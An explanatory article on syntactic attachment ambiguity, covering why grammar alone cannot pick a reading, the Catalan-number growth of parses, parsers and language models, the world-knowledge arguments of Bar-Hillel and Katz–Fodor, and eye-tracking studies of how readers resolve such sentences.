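# World knowledge in resolving syntactic ambiguity, and whether language models can supply it

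## What structural ambiguity is

A sentence is structurally ambiguous, or syntactically ambiguous, when the grammar allows more than one way of grouping its words and the groupings differ in meaning. A standard example is "I saw the man with the telescope." Either the speaker looked through a telescope and saw a man, or the speaker saw a man who had a telescope. The individual words mean the same thing in both readings, but "with the telescope" modifies "saw" in the first and "the man" in the second.

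Such sentences seldom cause misunderstandings between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ambiguity* (2011) points out that a sentence can be ambiguous without anyone doubting what the speaker meant. Listeners usually settle on one reading without noticing the other, often with the help of world knowledge, which is knowledge of what things are like and what usually happens, rather than of the language. Computer programs have had more difficulty. In *Context-Free Grammars and Constituency Parsing*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call ambiguity the most serious problem for programs that work out the structure of sentences.

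### Phrases and attachment

Words group into phrases, and phrases group into larger phrases. A noun phrase has a noun at its core ("the man"), a verb phrase has a verb ("saw the man"), and a prepositional phrase consists of a preposition and a noun phrase ("with the telescope"). One piece of evidence for these units is that a whole phrase can appear where some of its parts cannot. Jurafsky and Martin observe that "three parties from Brooklyn" can come before "arrive", but "from" alone cannot.

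Linguists write down the possible groupings as rules. Two of the rules in Jurafsky and Martin's miniature grammar of English matter here. One builds a verb phrase out of a smaller verb phrase plus a prepositional phrase. The other does the same for nouns: a noun, or a group of words built around one, plus a prepositional phrase makes a larger group of the same kind. "With the telescope" can enter the sentence by either rule, which gives two structures (the brackets mark phrases):

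- **Verb attachment:** I [[saw the man] [with the telescope]]. The phrase modifies the action, so the telescope is what the speaker looked through.
- **Noun attachment:** I [saw [the man [with the telescope]]]. The phrase modifies "man", so the telescope is something the man had.

Attachment is the choice of which earlier word or phrase a later phrase modifies. In "I saw the man with the telescope", the phrase "with the telescope" can modify "man" (noun attachment) or "saw" (verb attachment). A pronoun shows the difference because it replaces a complete noun phrase. Under noun attachment, "him" can replace all of "the man with the telescope", giving "I saw him", but under verb attachment it can replace only "the man", giving "I saw him with the telescope". Both structures follow the rules of grammar, so those rules cannot determine which one is intended.

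A Groucho Marx joke uses the same two structures. Listeners tend to read "I shot an elephant in my pajamas" with verb attachment, so that the hunter is wearing the pajamas. He then wonders how the elephant got into them, which requires noun attachment.

### Ambiguous words, vague words and sentences cut short

"I went to the bank" is also ambiguous, but only because "bank" can mean a financial institution or the side of a river. The sentence has the same structure either way. Linguists call this lexical ambiguity. Lexical and structural ambiguity can occur together. In "I saw her duck", "duck" can be a noun or a verb, and the grouping of the words changes with it. The speaker either saw a bird that belongs to her or saw her lower her head.

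Vagueness differs from ambiguity. The word "bald" has one meaning without a sharp boundary, so some heads are neither clearly bald nor clearly not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such borderline cases as the hallmark of vagueness. In *Ambiguity and vagueness*, Kennedy distinguishes the two by where the uncertainty lies. Vagueness involves uncertainty about what a particular term means, while ambiguity involves uncertainty about the mapping from one level of representation to another (for a structural ambiguity, from the string of words to its structure). A word can also be merely general. "Aunt" covers both a mother's sister and a father's sister, but it needs only one dictionary entry. The telescope sentence is neither vague nor merely general, because it can have two truth values even when no detail is missing and the case is not borderline. If the speaker had the telescope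 and the man was empty-handed, the sentence is plainly true on one grouping and plainly false on the other.

A structural ambiguity is global if it lasts to the end of the sentence, and temporary (or local) if later words resolve it. The telescope sentence is still ambiguous after its final word, and only context or world knowledge can settle it. In "She knows the answer is wrong", the ambiguity is temporary. Up to "answer", a reader can take "the answer" as the thing she knows, but "is" rules that out because "the answer" must now be the subject of its own clause. When the early words strongly suggest a grouping that later words rule out, the result is called a garden-path sentence.

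### Relative clauses, coordination and other cases

Prepositional phrases are not the only phrases with a choice of attachment. A relative clause is a clause that modifies a noun, such as "who had a beard", and in "the son of the man who had a beard" it has two nouns to choose from:

- **High attachment:** [[the son of the man] [who had a beard]]. The son had the beard.
- **Low attachment:** [the son of [the man [who had a beard]]]. The father had it.

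"High" and "low" refer to positions in linguists' tree diagrams of sentences, where a larger phrase sits above the smaller one inside it. A small change of wording can make this ambiguity temporary. In "the son of the woman who hurt himself", "himself" can refer only to the son, so a reader who has attached "who" to "the woman" must revise that interpretation.

In coordination, the joining of phrases with words like "and" or "or", it can be unclear how much a modifier covers. "Old men and women" is either [old [men and women]], where everyone is old, or [[old men] and [women]], where the women may be of any age. Other constructions can be ambiguous too. A "superfluous hair remover" is either a remover of superfluous hair or a hair remover that is itself superfluous. "We saw the Eiffel Tower flying to Paris" can mean that we were flying or that the tower was.

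Many linguists would also count scope ambiguities as structural. In these, it is unclear which of two expressions governs the other. For example, "Someone is in a car accident every 10 seconds" has a reading in which the same person is in every accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, from which the example comes, notes that linguists disagree about whether differences of scope are differences of structure. Attachment ambiguities are less disputed, and researchers have most closely studied those in which a prepositional phrase follows a verb and its object.

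Ordinary prose is full of structural ambiguity. Jurafsky and Martin analyze a news sentence about President Kennedy, who was to speak on the Berlin crisis "to the American people over nationwide television and radio". "Nationwide" may modify both "television" and "radio", or only "television". "Over nationwide television and radio" may describe how the address will be delivered, but the grammar also lets it attach to "people" or to "night", which appears earlier in the sentence. Most of these alternatives make so little sense that readers have to search for them.

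### How the readings multiply

The two attachment rules can apply to their own output, so a speaker can go on adding prepositional phrases, and the number of structures grows much faster than the number of phrases. Take "I saw the man on the hill with the telescope". "On the hill" can attach to the verb or to "man". "With the telescope" can attach to the verb, to "man" or to "hill". That makes six combinations, but one of them is impossible. If "on the hill" goes with the seeing, then "the man" is already complete, and "with the telescope" cannot reach back across the hill to join it. Five are left:

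1. I [[[saw the man] [on the hill]] [with the telescope]]. The seeing took place on the hill and through the telescope.
2. I [[saw the man] [on [the hill [with the telescope]]]]. The seeing took place on the hill that has a telescope.
3. I ] [with the telescope]]. The man was on the hill, and the speaker looked through the telescope.
4. I [saw  [with the telescope]]]. The man was on the hill and had the telescope.
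5. I [saw [the man [on [the hill [with the telescope]]]]]. The man was on the hill that has a telescope.

With a third phrase the count rises to 14, and with a fourth to 42. These are Catalan numbers, a sequence familiar from the mathematics of counting:

C(k) = (1/(k+1)) × binomial(2k, k)

Here binomial(2k, k) is the number of ways to pick k things out of 2k. For k = 3 that is 20, and C(3) is a quarter of that, or 5. C(k) is the number of ways to bracket a row of k+1 items into nested pairs. A verb, its object and n prepositional phrases make a row of n+2 items, so the number of structures is C(n+1), or 2, 5, 14 and 42 for n = 1 to 4.

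You can check the 5 by hand from where the outermost bracket divides the row "saw, man, hill, telescope". A cut after "saw" leaves three items on the right, which can be grouped in two ways (structures 4 and 5). A cut after "man" leaves two items on each side, which can be grouped in only one way (structure 2). A cut after "hill" leaves three items on the left, which can again be grouped in two ways (structures 1 and 3).

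*Coping with Syntactic Ambiguity* (Church and Patil, 1982) made the connection between prepositional phrases and this sequence well known in language processing. Its example, "Put the block in the box on the table", has two structures. In one, the block already in the box goes on the table, and in the other, the block goes into the box that is on the table. Adding "in the kitchen" makes five structures, and a fourth phrase makes fourteen. These counts are one step behind those for the telescope sentence in the sequence because "put" requires a phrase saying where the block goes. Church and Patil called constructions of this kind "every way ambiguous", meaning that every bracketing of the pieces is grammatical. Strings of nouns, stacked relative clauses and long coordinations are also every way ambiguous.

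When Church and Patil ran their own parser, EQSP, on "It was the number of products of products" and longer versions of it, the number of structures matched the formula. It followed the Catalan sequence up to nine prepositional phrases, where it reached 4,862. Lexical ambiguity increases the totals further, because the counts for each sense of a word add together. In one fragment they give, "total" may be a noun or a verb. The noun reading has 5 structures and the verb reading has 2, for 7 in all, and one more prepositional phrase raises the sum to 14 + 5 = 19.

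Large counts also turn up in natural requests, not just in artificial examples like "products of products of products". An earlier version of the work, an MIT memo from April 1982, has figures for about 500 sentences that the researcher Malhotra had collected from business people, who believed they were typing to a computer but were being answered by a person in another room. Church and Patil reported that almost 2% of the sentences had 300 or more structures according to EQSP. The highest count, 958, was for a request for the total costs of each product, from someone who had first remarked that allocating costs was a tough job and who presumably had one meaning in mind.

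### Parsers and language models

A parser is a program that takes a sentence and returns its structure, usually as a tree, which can be written compactly with brackets like those above. The classic method, the CKY algorithm (after Cocke, Kasami and Younger), works from short stretches of words to long ones. It tries every way of dividing each stretch in two and checks whether a grammar rule can join a phrase on the left to a phrase on the right. It stores the results in a table so that longer stretches can reuse them. The finished table contains every structure that the grammar permits. For "Book the flight through Houston", the miniature grammar in Jurafsky and Martin permits three: "through Houston" modifies the flight, modifies the booking, or fills a second slot that the verb provides, as "on the table" does after "put". The Catalan formula would predict two structures. The third comes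 from an extra rule, since the number of structures depends on the grammar. The table doesn't show which structure is intended, so a modern parser also scores them. A neural network, trained on sentences whose trees linguists have corrected by hand, scores each candidate phrase. The parser adds up the scores for each tree and returns the tree with the highest total.

A language model, unlike a parser, is built to predict text. Given some words, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Speech and Language Processing*, a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. After "all" is added, "the" gets 0.77. The probability of a longer continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given all the earlier words, so "all the" has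 a probability of 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. For a continuation w1, w2, ..., wn after a context h, P(w1...wn | h) = P(w1 | h) × P(w2 | h, w1) × ... × P(wn | h, w1...wn−1), where the bar means "given". These products shrink quickly. A toy model in Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *N-gram Language Models*, gives the sentence "I want English food" a probability of 0.000031. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition, so the log-probability of a text is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. The models behind today's chatbots calculate their probabilities with a large neural network. The network is first trained to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, and after each miss it is adjusted to make the right token a little more likely. Later stages train it to follow instructions, match people's preferences and reason. Nobody has to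 supply a grammar at any stage, and the output is a string of words with no brackets. A parser's tree shows which attachment it chose, but a researcher has to infer a language model's choice from its probabilities or from its answers to questions about the sentence.

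## The argument that grammar is not enough

A grammar often permits several structures for one sentence, and something other than the grammar has to pick among them. Since about 1960, linguists and computer scientists have argued that this something must include knowledge of the world. The argument has four premises:

1. The grammar permits more than one structure for the sentence.
2. Grammatical categories and word positions do not determine which structure the speaker meant.
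3. Limits on the kinds of thing that words can combine with do not determine it either.
4. The facts that do determine it have no evident limit.

If all four hold, then whoever or whatever picks the intended structure reliably must draw on an open-ended stock of facts.

Few people dispute the first premise. If anything, grammars permit more structures than their designers expect. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician at the Hebrew University and one of the first people to work on machine translation, recalled being surprised by his own procedure. It gave each word a list of possible categories and combined neighboring words until the whole string formed a sentence. The procedure produced four structures for "Paul thought that John slept soundly". In one of them, "that" points to a particular John, as in "that boy". Bar-Hillel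 judged this structure "doubtless grammatical", though he found it wildly implausible that anyone would mean it.

### Why categories and positions cannot decide

The second premise has something close to a proof, which uses a pair of sentences that differ in one word:

- We ate the pizza with forks.
- We ate the pizza with anchovies.

The forks go with the eating (verb attachment) and the anchovies go with the pizza (noun attachment). People usually quote the pair with "a fork", but then a rule could tell the sentences apart by the article. With "forks", both sentences consist of a pronoun, a verb, an article, a noun, a preposition and a plural noun, in that order. A procedure that uses only categories and positions gets the same input for both sentences, so it must give the same answer. That answer is wrong about the anchovies if it is verb attachment, and wrong about the forks if it is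 noun attachment.

Choosing at random does no better. A procedure that picks verb attachment with probability p is right about the forks with probability p and right about the anchovies with probability 1 − p, so it gets one of the two right on average, whatever p is.

Adding the verb and the preposition to the input changes nothing, because both sentences contain "ate", "pizza" and "with" and differ only in the last noun. In *Statistical Learning of Natural Language*, Sarkar contrasts an easier pair, "I bought the shirt with pockets" and "I washed the shirt with soap", where a rule could attach the "with" phrase to the noun after "bought" and to the verb after "washed". But the same rule fails on "I bought the shirt with cash" and "I washed the shirt with pockets".

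Nor does it help to give the grammar's rules probabilities. In a probabilistic grammar each rule has a probability, and the probability of a tree is the product of the probabilities of all the rules in it. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare apply this to "workers dumped sacks into a bin". The two trees differ only in the attachment rule, which adds the prepositional phrase (PP) either to a verb phrase (VP) or to a noun phrase (NP). They share every other rule, including the rules that introduce the words. If R is the product of everything the trees share, then:

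P(verb attachment) = P(VP → VP PP) × R

P(noun attachment) = P(NP → NP PP) × R

When we divide one line by the other to compare the trees, R cancels. If the noun-phrase rule has a probability of 0.2 and the verb-phrase rule 0.1, noun attachment wins by two to one for the sacks and the bin, the forks, the anchovies and every other sentence of this shape. The words have no effect on the choice. In *Lexicalized Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars*, Collins calls the basic version "a rather poor model" for parsing. The remedy is lexicalization, which lets the probabilities depend on particular words. Those probabilities come from counts in a corpus, so the counts stand in for facts about the world.

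The proof is sound, but it shows only that a procedure must treat "forks" and "anchovies" differently, which a list with two entries could do. The argument needs its other premises to show that the procedure requires knowledge of the world.

### When the kind of thing is enough, and when it is not

The simplest way to treat "forks" and "anchovies" differently would be to put them in different classes. A selectional restriction limits the kinds of things that a word's subject, object or other companions can denote. For example, the object of "drink" must be a liquid. If a dictionary lists such restrictions, knowledge of the language might be enough after all.

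Katz and Fodor (1963), in *The Structure of a Semantic Theory*, described a dictionary of this kind. Each sense of a word is a path through a series of "semantic markers", such as (Human), (Male) or (Color). Most paths end in a "distinguisher", which records what is peculiar to that sense. The distinguisher for one sense of "bachelor" is being a young fur seal without a mate in the breeding season. The markers of the words in a sentence rule out some of the other words' senses. In "The stuff is light enough to carry", the words "enough to carry" exclude the sense of "light" marked (Color) and leave the one marked (Weight). If no sense is left, the sentence is anomalous, as in "The paint is silent". Katz and Fodor had ambiguous words in mind, but the method extends to attachment. If the dictionary marks forks as tools and anchovies as food, and lets "eat" combine with a tool after "with",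 the method gives the right readings of the pizza sentences.

Some other choices between readings also require knowing only the broad class a thing belongs to. In *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, Winograd (1971) compares "A message was delivered by the next visitor" with "A message was delivered by the next day". The visitor did the delivering, while the day is a deadline, and a translator may have to build two different sentences. Knowing that visitors are people and days are units of time is enough to distinguish the two readings. Yuret (1997), in *Language*, gives a pair that is a little harder: "Fred saw the plane flying over Zurich" and "Fred saw the mountains flying over Zurich". Mountains do not fly, so Fred must be flying in the second sentence.

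Now take two sentences about a watch:

- She repaired the watch with the small screwdriver.
- She repaired the watch with the small dial.

Screwdrivers and dials are both small artefacts. Readers attach "with the small dial" to "watch" because they know that watches have dials and that nobody turns a screw with one. A defender of selectional restrictions could reply that the dictionary should mark "screwdriver" as a tool, leave "dial" unmarked, and let "repair" combine only with tools. This rule handles that pair but gives the wrong result for "She repaired the watch with a new dial". Most readers would take that sentence to mean that she fitted a new dial, since "repair" accepts a dial after "with" if the dial is a spare part.

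The finer class also fails when both nouns name tools. In "She cleaned the pocketknife with the corkscrew", the corkscrew is probably part of the knife, but in "She cleaned the pocketknife with the toothbrush", she scrubbed the knife with the toothbrush. A dictionary could handle this pair with a marker for things that pocketknives sometimes include, but that marker would record a fact about pocketknives. Katz and Fodor accepted a limit of this sort. In their theory, a dictionary can settle an ambiguity only if the competing senses differ in at least one marker, and they reserved markers for distinctions that run through the whole vocabulary.

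Winograd's best-known example makes the same point with a pronoun. City councilmen refuse some women a demonstration permit, either "because they feared violence" or "because they advocated revolution". A translator into French has to decide who "they" are, because French has masculine and feminine forms of the pronoun. Both groups are people, who can fear and advocate things, so selectional restrictions don't rule out either reading. The translator has to reason that councilmen usually favor law and order and are unlikely to be revolutionaries. This is an ambiguity of reference, and the sentence has the same structure either way. The version Winograd published in 1972 has "demonstrators" in place of the women and became the model for a family of machine tests, the Winograd schemas.

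### Facts without an evident limit

A reader needs a fact or two to understand each of the watch and pocketknife examples. The fourth premise concerns how many facts a reader would need for the whole language. Its most famous example comes from Bar-Hillel's appendix to his 1960 survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." A pen can be a writing implement or an enclosure for small children, and every reader chooses the enclosure. Bar-Hillel attributed this to readers' knowledge of the relative sizes of toy boxes, writing pens and playpens, which he said no computer had. He claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" would get the sentence right.

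The ambiguity here is in the word "pen", so it is lexical, not structural. But the same sort of fact can settle where a phrase attaches. Saba (2023), in *Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language*, gives the example "Put the book on the table in the briefcase". If "in the briefcase" modifies "table", the table is inside the briefcase. Tables are bigger than briefcases, so the book must be on the table now and about to go into the briefcase. Saba reported that a language model attached the phrase to "table", and took this as a sign that such models lack the knowledge. One answer from one model in 2023 is weak evidence for so general a claim, but the example shows that Bar-Hillel's point applies to structures as well as words.

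When Bar-Hillel put his argument to colleagues, they first asked why one could not simply give the machine the knowledge. He replied that the machine would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, a requirement he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that the number of facts a person knows is in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on.

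Katz and Fodor reached a similar view three years later by a different route. They asked what a theory would need in order to predict which reading people give a sentence in a particular setting. One of their examples is the question "Should we take junior back to the zoo?", which changes its sense if "the lion" or "the bus" replaces "junior". Junior is going for another visit, the lion is going home, and the bus is the means of transport. To get these right, the theory has to include the fact that people often keep lions, but not children or buses, in cages. Similarly, a shop that sells alligator shoes sells shoes made of alligator skin, while a shop that sells horse shoes sells shoes for horses. (Again, most of the work here is in choosing a sense or a relation between words, and not in choosing an attachment.)

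Katz and Fodor generalized from such cases that, for practically any fact, someone can construct an ambiguous sentence that the fact resolves. They had made this into a party game in which one player named a fact, however obscure, and the others looked for the sentence. They admitted that the game was "not remarkably amusing" but found it "surprisingly convincing". A complete theory of how settings select readings would therefore have to contain all the knowledge that speakers share, and someone would have to keep it up to date. They saw no serious possibility of organizing so much knowledge. They concluded that a semantic theory should say which readings a sentence has and leave the choice among them to something else. This conclusion concerns what belongs in linguistics and does not imply that no machine could make the choice.

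The party game supports the fourth premise well, at least in the sense that nobody can name in advance a class of facts that will never matter. The infinity of facts about chairs is a weaker argument, because all of those facts follow from one stored fact and some arithmetic. Bar-Hillel himself said that people infer them instead of storing them. He complained that nobody had yet proposed a serious scheme by which a machine would make the same inferences in the same circumstances, which was a claim about the state of the art in 1960. People have finite memories and manage to understand each other, so an unlimited supply of potentially relevant facts cannot by itself make the task impossible.

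Another approach is to limit the world knowledge needed. Katz and Fodor accepted that a limited theory could work if it restricted the information it drew on, and Winograd soon built a program along these lines. It conversed in typed English about a simulated table with toy blocks, pyramids and a box, using a vocabulary of about 200 words. The parser checked whether each phrase made sense as soon as it found it, rather than after parsing the whole sentence. Where possible, it also checked whether the phrase agreed with the program's information about the blocks.

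*A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) includes a sample conversation with a true attachment ambiguity, in the command "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box". This could mean moving a pyramid that is on a block into the box, or moving the pyramid onto a block that is in the box. General facts about pyramids and boxes cannot settle which is meant, since both actions are ordinary. The program took the second reading because only that one made sense in the scene on the table at that moment. It used situational knowledge, meaning knowledge of the particular scene, which the original argument tends not to distinguish from knowledge of how the world usually is.

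### Where word meaning ends

The step from selectional restrictions to world knowledge assumes a distinction between what a word means and what people know about the thing it names, but that distinction may not be sharp. In "She paddled down the river in a canoe", the grammar lets "in a canoe" modify "river", but readers reject this because canoes go in rivers, not the other way around. *Five Generations of MT*, a chapter on machine translation, describes two views of this fact. Linguists of one school would count it as part of the meaning of "canoe", while people in artificial intelligence would be more likely to call it a fact about the world. According to the chapter, there is probably no clear philosophical distinction between the two views, but they lead to different results in practice when someone tries to program them.

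Dictionaries also mix knowledge of language with knowledge of the world. *Disambiguating Prepositional Phrase Attachments by Using On-Line Dictionary Definitions*, by Jensen and Binot at IBM, described tools that used ordinary dictionary definitions to decide attachments. This was meant to save programmers from entering such information by hand. If a dictionary defines a fork as an implement for eating, it already contains the fact needed to resolve the ambiguity in the pizza sentence.

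Katz and Fodor proposed that markers represent the part of a word's meaning that is systematic in the language, and distinguishers the rest. But they also wrote that, in the end, only correct interpretations of sentences could justify treating a piece of information as one or the other. This makes the boundary hard to maintain, because every ambiguity that some fact would resolve becomes a reason to turn that fact into a marker. Their own party game suggests that there is no limit to such reasons.

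Their remark about "alligator shoes" suggests a better test, which is whether a fact could change while the word kept its meaning. They wrote that the right reading depends on the fact that "to date" alligators do not wear shoes. If alligators began to wear them, the word "alligator" would mean what it means now, but the shop's advertisement would become ambiguous. The fact about shoes is therefore a fact about the world. So is the fact that a watch has a dial, since a digital watch has none and is still a watch. The fork is less clear, because an object that nobody could eat with would hardly count as a table fork. The pizza sentences, which almost everyone uses to illustrate the need for world knowledge, thus depend more on word meaning than the watch sentences do.

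Some facts clearly belong in a dictionary and others in an encyclopedia, but many are hard to place. This is a bigger problem for Katz and Fodor, who needed the boundary to keep semantics manageable, than for the argument that grammar is not enough. That argument requires only that readers get the facts from somewhere. Moving "canoes go in rivers" from the encyclopedia to the dictionary makes the dictionary longer, but the reader still has to know just as much.

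### Cues in the sentence and the conversation

Another objection is that the argument treats sentences as bare strings of words, which people seldom encounter. In speech, intonation can mark the grouping. In "I saw the man with the telescope", a slight break after "man" favors verb attachment, while running "the man with the telescope" together favors noun attachment. Writers can use commas and hyphens. A "superfluous-hair remover" can only be a remover of superfluous hair. Word order helps too, since in "With the telescope, I saw the man" the phrase can only modify "saw".

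Cues such as intonation settle many sentences without any world knowledge, because the speaker has already chosen a reading and signals it. When the cue is missing, the listener or reader has to work out which reading is meant. Print has no intonation, and a speaker who doesn't notice an ambiguity has little reason to mark it.

Nearby sentences can also decide which reading is right. In Katz and Fodor's example, the speaker says "I shot the man with a gun" and adds that the man would have fired first if he had had one too. The second sentence implies that the man had no gun, so the gun in the first sentence was the speaker's. A reader needs to understand "if", "had had" and "too", but needs no particular knowledge of guns.

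Surrounding text is not always enough to resolve an ambiguity. In a 1949 memorandum that helped to start research on machine translation, the mathematician Warren Weaver suggested that the meaning of an ambiguous word becomes clear if one looks at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this is true for intelligent readers, who bring their knowledge to the text, and that Weaver was wrong to extend it to machines. The story of little John supplies plenty of context, but a reader with no idea of the sizes of pens and boxes still could not tell which kind of pen is meant.

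Blackmore and Stone (2025), in *Can LLMs Disambiguate Grounded Language*, give some figures on how often such cues suffice in one kind of text, captions of outdoor photographs. They collected 730 captions in which two prepositional phrases follow a noun, such as "A toddler with eggs in a bowl". The second phrase can attach to either of two nouns, rather than to a verb or a noun. In 532 of the captions, or 73%, the attachment made no difference to what the caption said about the picture. For example, if people are on a ride at a fair, both the people and the ride are at the fair. The attachment mattered in the other 198 captions, and Blackmore and Stone needed the photograph to decide 19 of them.

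Simple patterns covered many of the 198. Where the second preposition was "of", the phrase attached to the nearer noun in all 33 cases. English speakers normally put an "of" phrase right after its noun, so in "picture in gallery of sculpture", "of sculpture" describes the gallery. Where the last noun phrase contained a pronoun, as in "A woman with feathers in her hair", the phrase attached to the nearer noun in 36 of 39 cases. Where the prepositions were "in" and then "on", it attached to the first noun in all 17 cases. These rules can be applied without knowing anything about sculpture or feathers. But Blackmore and Stone counted the patterns in a small set of photo captions, which are an unusual kind of writing, so the near-perfect figures may not hold for other texts.

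World knowledge can help resolve an ambiguity even when it doesn't make the correct reading more plausible. In the caption "dog with head in snow", readers attach "in snow" to "head", although it might seem likelier that the whole dog is in the snow. If "in snow" modified "dog", "with head" would add only that the dog had a head. Readers already know that dogs have heads and expect captions to be informative, so they reject that reading.

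### Certainty and good guesses

The caption patterns suggest a deeper reply to the argument, which is that being right most of the time may not require the knowledge needed to be right every time. *Attaching Multiple Prepositional Phrases*, a 1997 parsing paper, takes this position. It grants that an exact solution needs complex reasoning and a good deal of semantic knowledge, but tries to approximate that solution with statistics.

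A little arithmetic shows how this fits with the proof about forks and anchovies. Let x stand for everything a rule takes into account, such as the verb and the preposition. Let P(x) be the share of sentences with those features, and p(x) the proportion of them in which verb attachment is correct. The best the rule can do is to choose the commoner answer for each x, and its error rate is then:

E = sum over all x of P(x) × min(p(x), 1 − p(x))

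If sentences beginning "We ate the pizza with" continue with toppings and cutlery equally often, the rule gets half of them wrong. If nine out of ten continue with toppings, the rule can always choose noun attachment and get only a tenth wrong. The proof shows that E is above zero wherever such pairs occur, but the size of E depends on what people write about, which an argument about grammar cannot establish.

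Bar-Hillel anticipated this reply and rejected it. Some machine translation groups were ready to settle for output that was "95%" correct, a slogan of the time that he did not take literally. He thought this compromise was dangerous because readers of a smooth translation can't easily tell which sentences are wrong. He preferred a rough translation that left the doubtful choices to a human editor. He also warned of the "80% fallacy", the belief that a method that has solved most of a problem will soon solve the rest. For example, a program might cut the possible renderings of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty. Those eighty could come from just four words with three possible renderings each, but resolving these words might take many times the effort already spent.

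Later work on parsing gave him some support on this point. In 2016 Google released SyntaxNet, a parser it described as the world's most accurate. Blackmore and Stone quote Slav Petrov, who wrote the announcement, as saying that the major source of remaining errors was cases like prepositional-phrase attachment. He said these cases require real-world knowledge, such as knowing that a street is unlikely to be located in a car.

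Still, Bar-Hillel compared machines with a competent human translator, who cannot be certain either. He allowed that little John's story might be part of a fairy tale, in which case a box could be inside a writing pen. Someone could use anchovies to scoop up pizza. Another of Saba's sentences, "The gangsters decided to sell the shotguns in the U-Haul truck", most likely concerns shotguns that are in the truck, but it could also describe a sale inside the truck. World knowledge and corpus statistics both make one reading much more probable than the other, but they differ in which cases they get right and how often those cases come up. Bar-Hillel admitted that he had no idea how often sentences like his occurred, and was ready to believe that a whole scientific article might contain none.

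The argument therefore holds, but in a weaker form than its early proponents gave it. A method can attach many phrases correctly from word order, prepositions and other cues that involve no facts about the world. To get both watch sentences right, and to keep doing so with new combinations of nouns and verbs, it has to respond to differences between screwdrivers and dials that match what people do with them. The argument does not depend on where the method gets this sensitivity. Bar-Hillel, Katz and Fodor were thinking of facts that someone would have to collect and organize, and their objections do not cover a system that picks up such facts by learning to predict text.

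## How people use plausibility

Readers need some knowledge of watches to understand "She repaired the watch with the small dial". Psychologists have disagreed since the early 1980s about when readers use such knowledge. Readers might choose a structure by grammar alone and use plausibility (the likelihood of the situation a reading describes) only to catch mistakes, or plausibility might influence the choice from the start. In *The Effect of Plausibility*, Rayner, Warren and colleagues wrote that plausibility undoubtedly affects parsing, but called the data "indecisive" on whether it affects the initial decisions or only later reanalysis.

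### Two theories of the first choice

The structure-first position is the psycholinguist Lyn Frazier's garden-path theory, which holds that readers build a single structure as the words arrive, using only grammatical categories, and revise it if it doesn't make sense. They choose the structure by two principles. Under Minimal Attachment, they choose the tree with the fewest nodes, or labeled points in the diagram. When the counts are equal, they follow Late Closure and attach new words to the clause or phrase they are currently building. In "Tom said Ann had called yesterday", Late Closure makes "yesterday" the day of the call. It also predicts low attachment for relative clauses, which does not hold in every language. According to a review by the psychologist Gerry Altmann, both principles were originally proposed as ways to reduce the load on memory.

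When a prepositional phrase follows a verb and its object, Minimal Attachment favors attaching it to the verb. In Frazier's grammar, a verb phrase can directly contain a verb, a noun phrase and a prepositional phrase, so verb attachment needs no additional node. Noun attachment needs one more noun phrase, "the man with the telescope", to contain "the man". This prediction depends on the grammar. In Jurafsky and Martin's miniature grammar, verb attachment needs an additional verb phrase, so both attachments need the same number of nodes. Late Closure would then favor noun attachment, because the object is the most recent phrase.

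Frazier and Rayner (1982), in *Making and Correcting Errors during Sentence Comprehension*, tested both principles by recording people's eye movements as they read. People read sentences that followed the principles faster than comparable sentences that violated them. They slowed down when their eyes first landed on the words that ruled out the preferred structure. Ferreira and Clifton (1986) attribute such delays to the extra work of replacing a simple analysis with one that has more nodes. Early commitment is compatible with either position, though, because readers could base it partly on plausibility.

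In rival, constraint-based accounts, several structures are available at once and compete. Spivey (2002) describes the weight of each structure as depending on how often the words occur in it. Readers continuously compare the structures with everything else they know, including how well a noun fits the role a verb gives it and what the conversation has been about. They may still have a general preference for one structure, but it is one influence among several, and they can use plausibility without applying that preference first.

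### The spy, the cop and the revolver

Rayner, Carlson and Frazier (1983) recorded eye movements for pairs of sentences like these:

- The spy saw the cop with binoculars but the cop didn't see him.
- The spy saw the cop with a revolver but the cop didn't see him.

A revolver is not something people see with, so plausibility favors noun attachment in the revolver sentence and verb attachment in the other. Altmann's *The Resolution of Local Syntactic Ambiguity by the Human Sentence Processing Mechanism* (1985) gives another pair from Rayner, Carlson and Frazier, in which a burglar "blew open the safe with the dynamite" or "with the diamonds". The versions with noun attachment took significantly longer to read. Rayner and his colleagues concluded that readers first attach the phrase to the verb, as Minimal Attachment predicts, and try the noun only when the result is implausible.

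They also tested a different ambiguity. "The florist sent the flowers was very pleased" is grammatical if someone sent the flowers to the florist. Replacing "florist" with "performer" makes that situation more typical. McRae, Spivey-Knowlton and Tanenhaus (1998), in *Modeling the Influence of Thematic Fit (and Other Constraints) in On-line Sentence Comprehension*, report that readers slowed down at "was very pleased" on a first pass, compared with ordinary sentences, but that their total reading time, which includes rereading, was shorter for the performer version. Plausibility seems to have helped readers revise their first interpretation, but not choose it. However, the difference in plausibility was small because, as McRae and colleagues remark, florists have to be sent flowers before they can send them to customers.

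The slow reading of the diamonds sentence has another possible explanation. After "The burglar blew open the safe with", readers may expect an explosive because they know how safes are blown open. "Diamonds" would then surprise even readers with no general preference for verb attachment.

Taraban and McClelland (1988), in *Constituent attachment and thematic role assignment in sentence processing*, separated the two explanations. They used sentence completions and ratings to find which attachment people expected after each beginning. They also measured reading times for the full sentences using self-paced reading, in which people press a key to see each new word. In a sentence such as "The thieves stole all the paintings in the museum while the guard slept", the beginning leads people to expect noun attachment, and "in the night" instead of "in the museum" would violate that expectation.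 Reading times just after the prepositional phrase followed people's expectations rather than Minimal Attachment. The preference with their new sentences was nearly as large as with the 1983 sentences, but in the opposite direction.

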